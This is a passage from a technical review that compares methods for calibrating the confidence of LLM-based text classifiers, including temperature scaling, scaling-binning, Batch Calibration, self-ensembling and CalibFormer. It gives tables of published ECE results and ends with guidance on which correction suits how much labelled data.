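| Scaling-binning, zero-shot prompts | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
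| Scaling-binning, per number of examples | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Scaling-binning, per prompt | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.014 |

A single temperature can fail to correct an in-context classifier partly because its calibration error differs between prompts. Suppose a two-label classifier has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80 with one prompt, and a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.85 with another. The ECE is 0.15 for each prompt. The best single temperature for both is 1.6, which changes the confidences to 0.86 and 0.63 and lowers the average ECE only to 0.14. Separate temperatures of 2.1 and 0.49 would remove the error.

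Llama 2 7B depended heavily on its prompt. With two examples on AGNews, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points over ten repetitions. Fitting a separate temperature for each prompt gave Llama its best or equal-best temperature-scaling results on all four datasets. Examples hardly affected Flan-T5, the model in the other study, so one temperature could suit nearly every prompt.

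But fitting a separate temperature for each prompt helped only a little on SST-2, so something else must limit temperature scaling there. Label bias, which a temperature can't correct, is a likely cause.

The two studies' results also differ less than the percentages suggest. After correction, Li and colleagues' in-context classifiers had ECEs of 0.07 to 0.08, and Llama's were 0.08 on SST-2 and AGNews. Flan-T5 was severely overconfident before correction, which a single temperature easily fixes, while Llama started with an ECE of about 0.1 and had little such error to remove.

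The lowest ECEs reported for scaling-binning on SST-2 look too low. All the zero-shot accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for SST-2 and AGNews are multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 test texts. With that many texts, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance if all its confidences fell in one bin, and about 0.03 if they were spread over ten. The published values with one or more examples in the prompt are between 0.004 and 0.013 when the correction is fitted separately for each number of examples or each prompt. Perhaps the corrected confidences were nearly the same for every text, which would make them useless for a gate, or perhaps the fitting and test texts overlapped. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations. On RTE, where the results are less extreme, scaling-binning did no better than a temperature fitted per prompt.

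Li and colleagues warn against fitting T on texts with imbalanced labels. When they did this with a batch of Manifestos sentences, ECE was 0.9333 in all four setups. This is almost certainly an artefact, because the four classifiers had different accuracies, between roughly 0.2 and 0.4, and even a temperature so low that every confidence became 1 would give ECEs of only about 0.6 to 0.8. The warning is still reasonable. If the batch contains mostly labels that the classifier gets right, its accuracy there will be higher than on other texts, and T will leave it overconfident on those texts.

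### Batch Calibration

Batch Calibration needs no labeled examples, because it only subtracts each label's average score over a batch of texts from that label's score for each text. Zhou and colleagues developed it for zero-shot and in-context classifiers and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Li and colleagues report that correcting confidence after training reduced the zero-shot classifier's ECE on Manifestos from 0.432 to 0.036 and raised its accuracy from 0.209 to 0.336. The in-context classifier improved similarly. The fine-tuned classifier's accuracy was already 0.375, and it rose by only one point.

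The subtraction makes every label equally strong on average, which is harmful if the labels aren't equally common. NLU++ has a separate yes-or-no question for each possible intent, and "no" is nearly always right. Suppose "no" scores six points above "yes" on average. If it leads by five on a particular question, the subtraction leaves "yes" ahead by one, with a confidence of 0.73. If half of 40 questions become "yes" when only three should be, F1 can't exceed 0.26, even if all three intents are found. In the published results, the subtraction lowered F1 after SFT from 0.80 to 0.16.

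Shifting probability between labels does not seem to explain all of the improvement in ECE. On SST-5 after SFT, the classifier's mean confidence was probably about 0.91. Batch Calibration lowered it to at most 0.58, yet accuracy stayed at 0.50. A shift between labels would not normally lower confidence this much, because what one label loses another gains. The version that Li and colleagues used may therefore also flatten the probabilities.

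The SST-2 results support the same conclusion. Published zero-shot ECE fell modestly, from 0.907 to 0.788. If those values come from swapped labels, as the previous analysis suggests, the classifier would have gone from nearly calibrated, with confidence one point above accuracy, to clearly underconfident, with confidence 12 points below accuracy.

### Self-ensembling

Self-ensembling runs the same model several times on each text with different prompts and combines the results. Li and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction, the labelled examples, or both. The wording can be varied in every setup, but the examples can be varied only with ICL and SICL. The method requires no labels beyond those of any examples in the prompts, but using four prompts takes about four times the computation.

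They combined the results in three ways. Suppose three prompts give Positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30.

- The mean averages the probabilities and gives Positive 0.72.
- The maximum takes each label's highest probability, here 0.95 for Positive and 0.70 for Negative, and rescales the two to sum to 1. Positive gets 0.58.
- Majority vote picks the label with the most combined support from the prompts that chose it, then averages only those prompts. Positive gets 0.93.

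Majority vote discards any prompt whose answer differs from the majority, so it barely improved calibration and sometimes worsened it. Taking the maximum gave the lowest ECE in nearly every case. The table compares its best results with those of the other corrections on the same three datasets.

| Dataset and setup | ECE, uncorrected | Maximum over prompts | Batch Calibration | Temperature scaling |
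|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, zero-shot | 0.142 | 0.078 | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| SST-5, ICL | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| SST-5, SFT | 0.403 | 0.301 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| SST-5, SICL | 0.360 | 0.120 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Manifestos, zero-shot | 0.432 | 0.262 | 0.036 | 0.078 |
| Manifestos, ICL | 0.476 | 0.193 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| Manifestos, SFT | 0.201 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Manifestos, SICL | 0.214 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.093 |
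| Hate Speech, zero-shot | 0.318 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Hate Speech, ICL | 0.271 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.068 |
| Hate Speech, SFT | 0.354 | 0.239 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Hate Speech, SICL | 0.193 | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.031 |

The temperature-scaling column comes from single runs with slightly different starting values. For zero-shot SST-5 and Hate Speech, the starting values match those of the larger Flan-T5-XL, so the two temperature-scaling figures may be for that model.

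Li and colleagues report that self-ensembling reduced mean ECE by 43%. This figure agrees with the average reduction on these three datasets when each setup uses the combination of prompts and rule that worked best for it. Because the best combination is chosen using the test results, a user should expect a somewhat smaller reduction. On ANLI, the best reductions were only 4% to 9% across the zero-shot, ICL and SFT setups.

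The method tends to lower confidence whether or not it is too high. The mean can't be more confident than the separate runs are on average. Taking the maximum lowers confidence further, because different prompts raise different labels and the rescaling then shares the probability out more evenly. Adding prompts can only raise each label's maximum, so confidence tends to keep falling. On Manifestos, Li and colleagues found that ECE fell as they added sets of examples, as one would expect for a classifier that started out far too confident.

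The maximum rule would make an underconfident classifier's calibration worse. If the classifier is right 93% of the time and three prompts give its label probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the rule yields 0.82, compared with a mean of 0.85, and the gap to accuracy grows from eight points to 11. This case is realistic, since LLaMA-30B was underconfident on SST-2 with every number of examples from one to eight.

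### CalibFormer

Dhar and colleagues' method, CalibFormer, uses the few labelled examples in an in-context classifier's prompt as a small test set. Because the language model processes the examples in order, the method can read the model's label probabilities for each one before the correct label appears. If the model gets three of the first six examples wrong with a confidence of 0.95, there is little reason to trust the same confidence on the new text.

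CalibFormer is a separate small network with 0.61 million weights. At each position in the prompt it takes five numbers: the two highest label probabilities, whether the language model's previous prediction was right, the probability the model gave the previous true label, and the squared error of that probability. It outputs the probability that the model's label for the new text is right. A search then finds the temperature that gives the chosen label this probability, so the label stays the same and the other labels get probabilities too.

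Dhar and colleagues trained their correction method once, on three language models and ten datasets, so new users don't have to train anything. They tested it on four other models and eight other datasets. To prepare it for models that behave differently, they sometimes flattened the probabilities in the training data or replaced the true labels with simulated ones.

The main baselines were two versions of temperature scaling that fit a separate T for each prompt, also using the prompt's own examples. One predicts each example from those before it, and the other from about half of the remaining examples, chosen at random. The table shows average smooth ECE with randomly chosen examples.

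| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, preceding examples | Temperature, random half | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

Temperature scaling per prompt does much better here than it did for Llama 2, at least on the two very overconfident models. But it can make a model overconfident when the prompt has few examples, a weakness that ECE partly hides. On Gemini, whose prompts had only five, six or eight examples, it raised the Brier score over all labels from 0.246 to 0.261 or 0.254, depending on the version, while CalibFormer lowered it to 0.223. A model that is right 80% of the time gets every example right in about a third of five-example prompts. The best T is then as close to zero as the search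 allows, which pushes the model's confidence in its next answer close to 100%. CalibFormer has learned from many other tasks how much confidence a short run of correct answers justifies.

Two other competing methods did worse on Phi-4-mini, the only model they were fully tested on. Averaging over five orders of the same examples lowered ECE only to 0.214 and took five times the computation. In-Context Calibration, which uses the examples to correct label bias, raised ECE to 0.278.

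The network's design seems to matter less than its training. In a separate comparison, CalibFormer's average ECE was 0.054, and a logistic regression on summaries of the same features nearly matched it at 0.057. Using only the confidences and the record of right and wrong predictions gave 0.055. Isotonic regression, a flexible method related to histogram binning, did much worse at 0.111 because it was fitted only to the few examples in each prompt.

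CalibFormer can slightly harm a classifier that is already well calibrated. For Qwen on Amazon Counterfactual with similar examples, ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.063. CalibFormer also did worse than temperature scaling for Phi on When2Call. It doesn't apply to zero-shot classifiers or to fine-tuned ones without examples in the prompt, and it requires label probabilities for the examples as well as for the new text. With interfaces that don't return probabilities for text in the prompt, a prompt with eight examples takes eight extra requests. Dhar and colleagues found that the method still worked with probabilities estimated from 20 samples, but sampling multiplies the number of requests again. The only commercial model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four datasets with 200 texts per run.

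### Choosing a correction

The label counts for the first three methods in this table are rough guides based on the sampling errors above.

| Method | Input | Can it change the label? | Labelled texts | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Label scores | No | 100 or more | Fine-tuned classifiers, or one fixed prompt |
| Platt scaling | Score for one of two labels | Yes | 100 or more | Two labels, one of them favoured |
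| Scaling-binning | Confidences | No | Several hundred | Gates whose calibration must be measurable |
| Batch Calibration | Scores for a batch of texts | Yes | None | Zero-shot and ICL with balanced labels |
| Self-ensembling | Several runs per text | Yes | None | Classifiers known to be overconfident |
| CalibFormer | Scores for the prompt's examples | No | Those in the prompt | ICL |

Without labeled texts, nobody can check whether a correction has helped. Batch Calibration is reasonable for a zero-shot classifier if the classes are known to be about equally common, and risky otherwise. Self-ensembling makes sense where overconfidence is very likely, for example after fine-tuning on 50 texts. For a zero-shot classifier of unknown quality, it is safer to leave the confidences alone and label some texts.

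With five to 20 labelled texts and access to token probabilities, the best-supported choice is to put the texts in the prompt and use CalibFormer. A single temperature fitted on 25 texts may be off by eight points, which is acceptable only if the original error is much larger, as it often is after fine-tuning on little data. Someone with 50 labels can fine-tune on 40, record predictions for the other ten, and repeat this with a different ten until every text has a prediction. They can then fit the temperature on those 50 predictions and train the final classifier on all 50 texts, although its calibration may differ slightly from that of the five trial versions.

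With several hundred labelled examples, temperature scaling is the natural starting point for a fine-tuned classifier, or Platt scaling if there are two classes and the classifier favours one. An in-context classifier should keep one fixed prompt and have the correction fitted to it. Scaling-binning is worth adding when a gate relies on a confidence whose error can be measured, provided that AUROC doesn't drop. About half of the examples should be held out to measure how many errors pass the gate. The correction must be refitted whenever the prompt, the model or the kind of text changes.
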